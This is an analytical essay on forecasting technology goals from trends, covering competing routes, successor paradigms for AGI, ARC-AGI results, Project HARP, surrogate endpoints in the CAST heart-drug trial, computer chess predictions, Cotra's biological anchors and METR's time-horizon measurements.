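*Technology Forecasting* accepts that a limit argument can be valid if physical law rules out the goal itself, or if every route requires a difficult step that has no alternative. Branwen compares two proposals for producing human genomes selected for particular traits. One requires turning stem cells into eggs and sperm and back over many generations, and there is probably only one effective way to do this. The other assembles the DNA from scratch, and there are many competing methods for doing so. He bets on the second, although the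 first had a considerable head start.

### Successors that come late or never

The main weakness of the argument from many routes is that it assumes the routes are independent. If five independent routes each have a 20 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 67 per cent. But suppose that all five depend on the same unsolved problem, which has a 30 per cent chance of being solved, and that each route has a two-thirds chance of working if it is. Each route still has a 20 per cent chance, but the chance that at least one works is now only 30 per cent. A forecaster therefore learns little from the number of routes without some idea of what they have in common. Encouraging examples are also easy to find among famous projects, because projects that tried several routes and failed at all of them rarely become famous.

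A further problem with Kurzweil's version is that extending a field's trend means forecasting how often successors will arrive, and inventors have to come up with each one separately. Suppose that each new tool raises the ceiling tenfold and that successors have arrived every ten years. The field's measure then doubles about every three years over the long run. If the next successor takes 20 years instead, the measure will stall for about a decade, and the present tool's curve would not show this in advance. If the goal is three successors away, an 80 per cent chance of getting each one in time gives only a 51 per cent chance of getting all three.

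Some technologies have gone a long time without a successor. No faster engine has replaced jets on passenger routes, and nothing has restored the old growth in clock rates. Computing as a whole seems to have fared better because of graphics chips and multiple cores, but these do little for programs in which each step has to wait for the one before. Whether a field has found a successor may therefore depend on how broadly the forecaster states the goal.

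Modis supplied much of the data for Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, but he thinks Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of one very large S-curve for an exponential. He argues that anything subject to competition eventually meets natural limits or diminishing returns. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about how long the S-curves will take to level off. This is a larger concession than it seems, because a forecast is about timing.

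Fisher and Severini are unconvinced by either side. Technological progress, unlike internet use, has no obvious maximum that would justify an S-curve. They do cite evidence that progress is getting harder, including an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years. If so, research effort must double about every 13 years to keep progress steady. Many fields have managed that for a while, but none can do it forever by hiring more people.

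### How soon a new paradigm might arrive

Sceptics often say that language models can never become artificial general intelligence (AGI), that AGI needs a "new paradigm", and that it is therefore far off. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that a new paradigm is needed, but disputes that this means AGI is far off. He says the length of the wait depends on how large the missing advance is.

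He estimates this with Lindy's rule. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, dates from 2017 and was nine years old when he wrote. The rule therefore gives a median wait of nine years for another advance of that size, and a 25 per cent chance that it arrives within three. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25 per cent after about five years. These waits are about as long as many people expect AGI to take without any new paradigm.

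The result depends on which past breakthrough the missing one resembles. Alexander's list runs from the first neural networks in the 1950s to step-by-step reasoning in 2024, but leaves out the backpropagation work of 1986, on which both deep learning and transformers rely. The same rule gives very different waits for other choices:

| An advance as large as | Years since | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
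|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years |
| The transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years |
| Backpropagation (1986) | 40 | 13 years | 40 years |
| The perceptron (1957) | 69 | 23 years | 69 years |

An advance as important as the transformer might still not supply what language models lack, and the rule estimates only when such an advance will arrive. If only half of such advances would supply it, the chance of getting one that does within three years falls from one in four to about one in eight.

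Alexander answers two other objections. The first is that the easy discoveries come first, so the next one should take longer. He answers that growing fields attract more researchers, which tends to keep the time between advances roughly constant, and that AI has attracted them unusually fast. The second is that a new paradigm would need years of development. He replies that ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but most of that time went into building larger models, and AI companies now have the computers for that. This is a good reply if the new tool runs well on the same chips and learns from similar data, unlike backpropagation, which arrived before the chips and data it needed.

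He also suggests that AI companies have little reason to pursue new paradigms while larger models keep getting better. If larger models stopped improving, he expects a few months of confusion while the companies tried proposals they already had, and then progress at the old rate. This assumes that one of those proposals works. Researchers also had ideas for training networks with several layers in 1969, but having those ideas did not guarantee progress.

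Still, Astral Codex Ten's argument refutes the claim that AGI must be far off because it needs a new paradigm. It does not show that AGI is close. Even for an advance the size of the transformer, the rule gives a 75 per cent chance of waiting more than three years.

### The ARC-AGI puzzles

The ARC-AGI puzzles have been an unusually direct test of a prediction about larger language models. Chollet introduced the puzzles in 2019 to measure how well a system handles problems unlike those it has seen. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet held that language models mostly store and recombine patterns from their training data. He therefore predicted that making them larger would improve their skill at familiar tasks without enabling them to work out new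 rules as they went along.

For years the results supported him. GPT-3 solved none of the puzzles in 2020, and GPT-4o, a far more capable model, solved about 5 per cent in 2024. But in December 2024, o3, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering, scored 76 per cent, and 88 per cent with much more computing.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, then released harder ones. On ARC-AGI-2, leading scores rose from 3.0 per cent in May 2025 to 92.5 per cent in July 2026. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games without instructions, and people can solve all of them. ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) puts the best AI score around its release in March at 0.5 per cent. By September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's newest model had reached 62.7 per cent.

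On one reading, the newer systems are the same tool scaled up. As far as their developers have disclosed, they are still large networks that produce text piece by piece. Developers have trained them for longer and let them write more before they answer. If that counts as scaling, then scaling never had the limit Chollet described.

Chollet himself saw o3 as a real change, and said that no amount of extra computing would have got the same results from GPT-4. Developers had added a different kind of training, which rewards a model for solving problems correctly. The software around a model also matters. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's standard software and, on the same day, 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's features for managing the information available to the model. ARC Prize uses the lower figure to compare models.

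With "tool" defined narrowly, the second reading seems the better one, at least for the first set of puzzles. Four years of enlarging and refining language models had brought the score from zero to about 5 per cent, and the large jump came with a change in method. But this helps the sceptics less than it might appear. Chollet was still arguing in mid-2024 that language models were a detour from general intelligence, and o3's result came about six months later. Even if he was right about the old tool, the new one was a modification of it that an existing company could make quickly. (Whether high scores on such puzzles bring general intelligence nearer is a separate question.)

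Other prominent critics have kept their positions. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026) reports that LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. Expansión's *AGI has arrived*, from the same month, reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputes that GPT-6 Astra is AGI. According to Alexander, LeCun thinks AGI may come from some other form of deep learning, while Marcus expects it to come from deep learning combined with something else.

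LeCun's claim is about the limits of language models, and Marcus's is about what they have achieved so far, so neither implies that AGI is decades away. LeCun had studied a training method roughly similar to backpropagation by 1985, and he left Meta in 2025 to found a company that is developing an alternative to language models. If he is right about their limits, his work on an alternative is one reason not to assume that AGI is far away.

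### What makes a successor likely

It helps if something already shows that the goal is possible. Birds did this for flight, human translators did it for machine translation, and the human brain does it for AGI. Alexander takes the brain as a reason to expect that AGI will use some kind of neural network. No such example exists for faster-than-light travel. An example is little help in predicting when the goal will be reached, since people watched birds for thousands of years before learning to fly themselves.

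A successor is also more likely if several candidates are already under development. When Rumelhart and colleagues published their method for training hidden units, two other methods already existed and two researchers had independently arrived at methods like theirs, so the next tool no longer depended on any one group.

A new tool also needs buyers who will pay for it. Concorde showed that supersonic passenger flight was possible, but few airlines wanted it at the price. Processor makers, by contrast, had a huge market for faster clocks but no replacement technology that solved the problem of heat.

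The human brain shows that general intelligence is possible, and AI research now has several rival approaches and a great deal of money. Even if language models have a limit, it is therefore risky to conclude that AGI must be far away. But these advantages don't mean that a successor to language models is imminent. Fusion power has had similar advantages since the 1950s, with the Sun as proof that fusion works, several competing reactor designs and government funding, yet no fusion plant sells electricity.

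## Measures that improve without bringing the goal nearer

Processor clock rates stopped rising long before they reached the level that Intel had promised. When the sufficiency premise is false instead, a measure can far exceed the level that the goal seemed to need without the goal being reached. The trend line doesn't show this problem, because the measure really is improving and may continue to improve.

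### When a trend bears on a goal

A trend is evidence that a goal is getting nearer only if three conditions hold:

1. Whatever people do to raise the measure also raises the chance of reaching the goal.
2. That link holds beyond the range of the measure that anyone has observed.
3. The other things that the goal needs are already there or are advancing as well.

The first condition concerns how a measure improves as well as how much. A school can raise its average exam mark by teaching better or by keeping weak pupils out of the exam. The average may rise by the same amount either way, but only better teaching helps pupils learn.

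A trend that can't predict when a goal will be reached may still limit the possible dates. A level of the measure is *necessary* if nobody can reach the goal without it. The trend line then gives an earliest date for the goal but no latest one. A level is *sufficient* if reaching it brings the goal about, given what else is in place. The trend line then gives a latest date, since the goal might be reached sooner another way. A measure that is merely *correlated* with the goal has moved together with it in the past, but raising it may do nothing for the goal, so its trend gives neither date. Height, for example, is necessary for landing on the Moon, but a climber who expects to get there just by going higher is wrongly treating it as sufficient.

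The third condition fails when something else is a bottleneck. Suppose that a clinic has enough vaccine for 600 people a day, enough syringes for 300 and enough nurses for 200. Each vaccination uses a dose, a syringe and some of a nurse's time, so the number of people the clinic can vaccinate is the smallest of the three:

min(600, 300, 200) = 200

Doubling the clinic's vaccine supply to 1,200 doses leaves the number of vaccinations at 200. Doubling the number of nurses raises it to only 300, not 400, because the clinic then runs out of syringes.

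The clinic's records could easily hide this. While vaccine was the scarcest input, vaccinations would have grown in exact proportion to the supply as it rose from 25 doses a day to 50, 100 and 200. Someone who extrapolated from that correlation would have forecast 400 vaccinations from 400 doses, but the clinic would still have managed only 200.

Many bottlenecks take effect more gradually. If a tool makes 80 per cent of a job ten times faster and doesn't change the rest, the job takes 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28 of the original time, so it goes about 3.6 times as fast. Further improvements to the tool still help, but they can never make the whole job more than five times as fast.

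### Guns that reached space but not orbit

Project HARP, which McGill University and the US Army ran in the 1960s, used guns to send projectiles to the edge of space and beyond. Murphy and Bull (1967), in *HARP 5-Inch and 16-Inch Guns at Yuma Proving Ground, Arizona*, describe the gun that went highest. It was a naval gun barrel with a 15-metre extension welded to the end, 36 metres long in all and pointing almost straight up. The engineers improved their results with the same 84-kilogram projectile, first by adding the extension and then by igniting the powder at several points at once:

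| Muzzle speed | Greatest height |
|---|---|
| 1,710 m/s | 107 km |
| 1,920 m/s | 142 km |
| 2,160 m/s | 180 km |

A projectile's height grows roughly with the square of its muzzle speed, so increasing the speed by about a quarter raised the height by more than two thirds. Guinness World Records' *Highest altitude reached by a gun-fired projectile* still lists the last figure, from November 1966, as the record.

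According to the U.S. Army's *Monster cannon celebrates 50th anniversary of world record setting shot*, the designers of HARP meant it to put satellites into orbit. By height alone, they almost succeeded. A spacecraft can circle the Earth briefly at 180 km before the thin air brings it down, and Yuri Gagarin's orbit dipped to about that height in 1961.

But the record projectile fell back to the desert, about 57 km from the gun by Murphy and Bull's estimate. A fall from 180 km takes a little over three minutes, and the climb takes about as long. The projectile was therefore moving sideways at only about 150 metres per second, while a satellite at that height needs about 7,800 metres per second to stay in orbit.

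A more powerful gun would not have solved the problem. Once a shell has left the gun and the atmosphere, only gravity acts on it. If it is moving more slowly than escape speed, which is about 11.2 km/s at the Earth's surface, its path is an ellipse with the Earth's centre at one focus. An ellipse is a closed curve, so the path leads back to the shell's starting point on the ground. Because the shell was climbing when it left that point, the last part of the path back to it lies underground. The shell must therefore hit the Earth before it completes one orbit.

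A shell fired at 45 degrees from an airless Earth at 7.9 km/s, the speed of a satellite skimming the surface, climbs to about 4,500 km. That is far higher than many satellites, but the lowest point of the shell's elliptical path is about 4,500 km below the ground, so it falls back to Earth. Raising the muzzle speed makes the ellipse larger, but the ellipse still crosses the surface, so no speed below escape speed gives a lasting orbit. At escape speed, the shell leaves Earth and doesn't come back.

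Isaac Newton's picture of a cannon that puts a ball into orbit is consistent with this. He imagined the cannon firing horizontally from a mountain that rose above the air, far higher than any real mountain, so that the lowest point of the orbit was the mountaintop.

The projectile needed a second push, which the gun could not give. A rocket that fires sideways near the top of the arc can raise the lowest point of the ellipse until the whole ellipse lies above the air. Gerald Bull, who led the project, knew this, and his report with Murphy mentions gun-launched rockets that were still in development. According to Amusing Planet's *Project HARP* (2022), the orbital version, Martlet 4, would have had three rocket stages, but the money ran out before anyone built one.

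A higher muzzle speed would have reduced the speed those rockets had to add to reach orbit, but without the rockets, the gun could keep setting records and get no closer to launching a satellite. It was already good enough for another goal, studying the upper atmosphere. In 1966 Murphy and Bull's team used it to measure the winds there 24 times by photographing glowing trails that the projectiles released.

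### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

For HARP, an engineer could work out from Newton's laws what was missing. Doctors can rarely do this for a drug, so they have had to think harder about when one measure can stand in for another. A *proxy* is a measure that people use in place of the goal because it is easier to observe. In a clinical trial, doctors call it a surrogate endpoint. For instance, a trial might measure blood pressure instead of heart attacks. Heart attacks are fairly uncommon, so the trial can then be shorter and need fewer patients.

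Some researchers were content with a surrogate that correlated well enough with the true outcome. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, demanded more. He wanted a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate to be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. To make this checkable, he turned it into a condition on the rate λ at which patients die, or suffer whatever the true outcome is, at time t:

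λ(t; S, x) = λ(t; S)

Here S is the history of a patient's surrogate up to time t, and x is the treatment. The equation means that if you already know this history, knowing which treatment the patient received doesn't help predict their risk any better. Prentice also required the surrogate to predict the risk.

The equation is false if a treatment affects deaths in a way that does not involve the surrogate. A surrogate may therefore be valid for one kind of treatment and not for another. Prentice thought blood pressure might be a suitable surrogate for comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but was unlikely to be suitable for drugs that lower cholesterol. Researchers could compare anti-smoking courses by how much people smoke afterwards, but they could not use that measure to judge a drug meant to prevent lung cancer.

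His condition is hard to satisfy. He considered whether trials of breast cancer screening could count advanced cancers instead of deaths. The definition of "advanced" would have to be broad enough that women without such a diagnosis almost never died of breast cancer, but narrow enough that women with the diagnosis faced the same risk whether or not they had attended screening. Broadening the definition makes the first requirement easier to meet and the second harder.

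Later reviewers have complained about this strictness. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the standard very high and probably unrealistic, and *Survival and Surrogate Biomarkers in Interventional Oncology Trials* calls it sound but impractical for most trials. Even a surrogate that meets the standard shows only whether a treatment affects the outcome, not by how much. That is enough for some medical decisions, but forecasting when a goal will be reached also requires knowing the size of the effect.

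The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) shows why Prentice wanted more than correlation. After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that start too early in the heart's lower chambers. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991), in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, note that these beats are a risk factor for cardiac death and that doctors often treated them with drugs. It was plausible that suppressing the beats would prevent deaths, because an extra beat can set off ventricular fibrillation, a quivering that stops the heart from pumping. But according to the *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias*, nobody had verified that suppressing them reduced the risk of sudden death.

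According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, the trial's patients had suffered a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour. The researchers first gave them one or more of three drugs to see whether any would suppress the extra beats. This worked for about three quarters of them. Only those patients went on to the main part of the trial, in which the researchers randomly assigned them to the drug that had worked or to a placebo. The researchers had therefore already seen the drug improve the proxy in every patient in the drug group.

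They stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in 1989, because too many patients on them were dying. Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) gives the totals after an average of ten months:

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other deaths | 3 | 5 |
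| All deaths | 63 | 26 |

Of these patients, 432 received encainide and 425 its placebo, while 323 received flecainide and 318 its placebo. The death rate was 8.3 per cent on the drugs and 3.5 per cent on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. A second trial tested the remaining drug, moricizine. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on the drug died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 without it.

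A correlation like the one between extra beats and deaths can arise even if the beats do no harm. Suppose half of all patients have badly damaged hearts. Of these, 80 per cent have frequent extra beats and 20 per cent die within a year. Of the other half, whose hearts are only slightly damaged, 20 per cent have frequent extra beats and 2 per cent die within a year. Suppose also that the beats make no difference to the risk of death within either half. Then 16.4 per cent of patients with frequent extra beats die (0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 2), compared with 5.6 per cent of those without them (0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 2). The beats predict death well because both result from the damage. A drug that removed every extra beat and did nothing else would leave the overall death rate at 11 per cent.

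This would explain why a drug failed to prevent deaths, but not why encainide and flecainide increased them. If the risk of death had depended only on the extra beats, patients whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed could not have died more often than the others. The drugs must have raised the risk in some other way, which is the kind of effect that Prentice's condition rules out. Echt and colleagues did not know how. Greenberg, Dwyer and colleagues (1995), in *Interaction of ischaemia and encainide/flecainide treatment*, later proposed that the drugs were dangerous when part of the heart ran short of blood.

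Doctors then applied the result of CAST too widely, according to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*. The trial covered only patients who had survived a heart attack, but doctors also came to avoid flecainide in patients with other heart conditions. Evidence that a proxy has failed, like evidence that it works, may hold only for the patients and treatments in the trial.

### Chess ratings and two goals

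In computer chess, the same trend led to one goal but not another. A chess program looks ahead by trying its possible moves, the opponent's replies, and so on. Faster computers let programs look further ahead, though with the usual shortcuts, each additional ply (a move by one side) takes about five or six times as much computing.

Chess players' ratings rise when they win and fall when they lose. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76 per cent, counting a draw as half a win. In the early 1980s, Ken Thompson had his chess program Belle play copies of itself that looked one ply (a single move by one side) less far ahead. Each extra ply added 246 points on average in his first experiment and 217 in a second. Other researchers tried the same with their own programs and found gains of roughly 200 to 230 points.

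Heinz's *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (2000) collected these results and warned that none was statistically reliable. Thompson had played only 20 games for each comparison. If the program that looks further ahead scores 75 per cent in 20 games, Heinz's method gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 56 to 94 per cent, which corresponds to an advantage of about 40 to 480 rating points.

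Heinz ran 17,150 games between copies of a commercial chess program, Fritz 6, looking 5 to 12 plies ahead, and found that the gain from each extra ply shrank as depth increased. When he enlarged the experiment to 24,000 games, the gain fell from 169 rating points at 6 plies to 84 at 12. An extra ply still helped, but assuming a constant gain of 200 points would have been too optimistic. It was also somewhat uncertain whether gains against a copy of the same program would be as large against people.

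People predicted a computer chess champion long before these experiments. In *Heuristic Problem Solving*, a lecture Simon gave in November 1957, Simon and Newell (1958) predicted one within ten years unless the rules barred it from competing (quoted in AGIRecord, *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell*). In 1968, David Levy, a strong Scottish player, bet that no program would beat him in the next ten years, and he won the bet (Computer History Museum, *Levy's Bet*). As late as 1984, a panel of experts could not agree whether a computer would ever defeat the best human player (Computer History Museum, *Endgame*).

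Levy then extrapolated from the best programs' ratings between 1967 and 1985 and found that they would reach the champion's level in 1994. *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993), a newsgroup discussion, cites this forecast and a survey of 43 experts and strong players at a 1989 tournament. One of them, Robert Hyatt, who wrote a leading chess program, had answered 2000, but during the discussion he changed his forecast to between 2010 and 2020. Kurzweil had predicted in 1990 that a computer would defeat the world champion by 1998 (AGIRecord, *Ray Kurzweil*).

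In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in a match of six games.

| Forecast | Made in | Predicted date | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | by 1967 | 30 years too early |
| Levy's trend line | 1986 | 1994 | 3 years too early |
| Survey median | 1989 | about 2000 | 3 years too late |
| Levy's own answer to the survey | 1989 | 2014 | 17 years too late |
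| Kurzweil | 1990 | by 1998 | none |
| Hyatt | 1993 | 2010–2020 | 13 to 23 years too late |

Levy's trend line was much more accurate than his own forecast. Simon and Newell had no such trend to extend in 1957, only a few early programs. Hyatt's error is the most instructive because he had a specific reason for it. His program couldn't evaluate whether a certain kind of advanced pawn would win the game or become a weakness, and it couldn't search far enough ahead to find out. He concluded that programs already searched well enough and were limited by their lack of chess knowledge. Deep Blue's engineers did add chess knowledge, with help from grandmasters, but their machine also examined around 200 million positions per second, so it didn't need to evaluate every pawn the way Kasparov would.

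One match did not show that Deep Blue was a stronger player than Kasparov. Levy (1997) ranked it among the world's top four, alongside Kasparov and two other grandmasters. But within about ten years, programs on ordinary computers were beating world champions.

The trend in ratings was a good guide to this goal. A rating summarises the results of games, so a program rated higher than the champion should usually beat him. Thompson had also increased the search depth without changing anything else in the program, and the rating had gone up. Hardly anything else was needed to reach the goal, although one participant in the 1993 discussion thought that a match might never happen, because no champion would agree to play a machine that kept getting stronger.

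Simon and Newell also claimed that "in a visible future" machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind (quoted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020). In 1958, they and their colleague Cliff Shaw wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour.

That was reasonable to think in 1958, because every known good chess player could also hold a conversation, plan a journey and learn a new game. Newell, Shaw and Simon also expected a strong program to play somewhat as people do, by picking out a few promising moves. If programs had improved in that way, their progress might have been better evidence about thinking in general.

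Others argued that computers would not beat the world chess champion because doing so would require general intelligence. In 1989, after defeating a predecessor of Deep Blue, Kasparov said that a computer able to beat the world champion would also be able to write the best plays and know everything about history and people, which he thought impossible. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had suggested in 1979 that a program that strong might get bored with chess and ask to talk about poetry. Simon and Newell shared the assumption that mastering chess required general intelligence, which made them too optimistic about general intelligence and Kasparov too pessimistic about chess.

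Deep Blue showed that a machine could play chess very well without broader ability. Its method depended on features of chess that most problems lack, such as exact rules, a short list of legal moves, a position that both players can see in full and a clear definition of winning. Chess ability was a fair sign of broader ability in people because of how people learn and play chess. Searching further ahead raised a program's rating in a different way. Prentice's point about treatments applies here too, since a sign that is valid when people study chess need not be valid when engineers build a faster search.

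### What a forecaster can know beforehand

Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* argues that people could recognise only in hindsight that computer chess did not mean general intelligence was near, and that some problems become apparent only gradually. Engineers can't find out how hard windblown rubbish is for a self-driving car until the car can stay in its lane, and the car won't drive far enough to meet many fire engines until it can cope with rubbish. The writer knew of nobody who had foreseen that people would disable such cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, and one car drove into wet concrete. A forecaster therefore can't list in advance everything that a goal requires.

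This is a serious problem for the third condition, that everything else the goal needs is present or advancing. It also tends to make forecasts too early, since unexpected requirements usually add work. But a forecaster can often test whether the measure is relevant to the goal at all, well before the goal is reached.

The best evidence comes from improving the measure by the means in question and seeing what happens to the goal. CAST did this for the heart drugs, and doctors could have run such a trial before prescribing them so widely. When the goal is decades away, researchers can't observe it directly, but they can still check whether the intervention affects anything besides the measure.

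One way to test whether improvement on a measure brings a goal nearer is to look for transfer, which is improvement at tasks that nobody built or trained the system to do. The chess computer Belle played at master level by 1983, but it could only play chess, however far ahead it searched. If searching further ahead in chess were a step towards general intelligence, searching eight plies ahead instead of three should have made Belle better at some other task too. Simon and Newell could not have known in 1957 how programs would get better at chess, but anyone who examined Belle in 1983, 14 years before Deep Blue's victory, could have seen that its way of improving did not carry over to other problems.

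The result of a transfer test can go out of date when the tool changes. In 2023, *The AI Progress Paradox* treated the successes of language models as many examples of a single achievement, because a person could do all the tasks in a few minutes without knowing the context. It compared them to a tennis player's wins in several tournaments, which are no reason to expect her to succeed at basketball. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks. Those tasks are mostly programming, but 12 hours is far longer than the few minutes that the paper took to be the limit for language models.

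A forecaster can also use a mechanism, an account of how raising the measure would achieve the goal. This was enough to settle the question for HARP before the first shot, but it gave the wrong answer for the heart drugs. Philosophers of medicine often cite the drug case to show that trial statistics are better evidence than reasoning about mechanisms. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes an objection by the philosopher Holman, who thinks the drug industry's financial interests distorted the evidence too much for the case to support that conclusion.

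Newton's laws account for every force that matters to a shell above the air, but the doctors' mechanism covered only what the drugs did to extra heartbeats. It left out the drugs' other effects on a damaged heart, and only a trial could show how much those mattered.

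## From AI benchmark trends to dates

David Levy could forecast when a computer would beat the world chess champion because he knew the champion's rating. People who forecast artificial general intelligence can extend many trends, but they don't know what level any of them must reach. For this reason, Yudkowsky and Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute left such extrapolations out of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nobody knows, for example, how low perplexity would have to fall before an AI could kill everyone.

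They add that better algorithms can make such a graph irrelevant. Suppose a forecaster tracks how much computing goes into training the largest models. If researchers then find a way to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing, a threshold for reaching the goal that was right last year is now ten times too high.

### A threshold from biology

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate a threshold anyway. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026) looks back at her forecast. Cotra tracked effective computation, the number of calculations used to train a model multiplied by how efficiently the training method uses them. Better algorithms therefore increase effective computation and don't change the threshold. Training GPT-3, the most advanced model at the time, took about 10²³ calculations.

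Cotra based several guesses at the threshold on biology. Some depended on how much the human brain computes and on whether an AI would have to learn to plan over seconds, weeks or years. Another was the number of calculations performed by all animal brains during evolution, about 10⁴⁵. She took a weighted average of these guesses, extended the growth in effective computation, and got a median date in the 2050s.

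Most forecasters now give dates between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Alexander, who wrote the retrospective, blames the difference on the growth rate Cotra assumed. She expected effective computation to grow 3.6-fold a year, but later estimates put the growth at about 10.7-fold, the result of multiplying 3.6-fold growth from more computing by 3-fold growth from better methods.

A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Alexander describes the distance to cross as about twelve orders of magnitude. If effective computation grows by the same factor g every year, the wait in years is

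12 / log₁₀(g)

If growth is 3.6-fold a year, the wait from 2020 is 21.6 years, until around 2042, while 10.7-fold growth shortens it to 11.7 years, until around 2032. Cotra's own model was more detailed and gave a later date. Tom Davidson's 2023 version, which allowed for AI speeding up research, gave 2043. When John Crox put the newer growth figures into that version in 2025, it gave 2030.

Most of the error came from Cotra's estimate that algorithms would improve by 30 per cent a year, when the actual rate was 200 per cent. She relied mainly on a study of how much computing it took to match an image classifier from 2012. The amount had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 70 per cent a year, and she adjusted this downwards because researchers can improve faster on a narrow task with a clear score. Later research found that methods improve far faster on hard tasks, where more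 easy gains remain. Cotra had said that she spent less time on this part of her model than on any other.

Alexander argues that the stranger anchors did little harm, since the date barely changes if one keeps only the brain-based anchor with a planning time of hours to days. The formula partly supports him. Setting the threshold a thousand times too low moves the date by about five years at Cotra's growth rate and by three at the faster one. But her evolutionary anchor was 22 orders of magnitude above GPT-3 rather than twelve, and the extra ten add almost ten years even at the faster rate.

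Nobody has tested the threshold, because nobody has built the kind of AI it applies to. The corrected date of 2030 matches what many people now expect, but they could be wrong in the same way. Alexander allows that the anchors may have been good luck. Yudkowsky rejected the method from the start, partly because he distrusted the anchors and partly because he expected a new paradigm to make the calculation obsolete. Alexander sees no such paradigm so far, though he grants that Yudkowsky was right that the 2050s were too late an estimate.

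### Human working time as the measure

METR's threshold of a month's work, or 167 hours, is easier to interpret than a count of calculations. But a time horizon is an estimate that METR makes in several steps.

The set that METR adopted in January 2026 has 228 tasks. Sixty-six, such as completing a single word of code, take people a few seconds. Another 157 range from looking up a fact to building and debugging software over many hours, and five are research engineering problems. METR times software professionals on the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that METR had no usable times for 29 per cent of tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

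Each AI system usually attempts each task eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a curve to the results. In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry gives a formula equivalent to

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon. The number β describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. METR estimates h and β separately for each system.

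Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote METR's original paper, explained in a January 2026 note for METR that a system with a four-hour time horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person four hours. People often misread the time horizon as how long the system works on its own, but when the system succeeds, it is usually much faster than the person.

These are some of METR's values:

| System | Released | 50% time horizon |
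|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four come from a January 2026 table. In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered the values for recent systems by up to 20 per cent. The 95 per cent interval for Claude Mythos Preview is 8.5 to 55 hours.

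*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* noted that its seven-month doubling time might have shortened from 2024. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 systems on the January task set, most of the new values fell within the earlier intervals, but the doubling time since 2024 was only 89 days. Other estimates from later in 2026 give about four months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, puts the recent pace at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. The writer expected the pace to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for correct solutions) takes up a sizable share of spending on computing. Companies can raise that share quickly only while it is small.

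The projected date depends on the starting point as well as the doubling time. The next table extends the trend to 167 hours, starting from METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and from each end of that estimate's 95 per cent interval.

| Doubling time | From 5.3 hours | From 12 hours | From 66 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | December 2028 | April 2028 | November 2026 |
| 4 months | October 2027 | May 2027 | July 2026 |
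| 89 days | April 2027 | January 2027 | June 2026 |

METR's 2026 task set could not show whether a system had met any of these dates. None of its tasks takes people more than 30 hours, and METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable. In June 2026 it published three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours), which it did not regard as robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, a difference of 4.6 doublings, or a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months.

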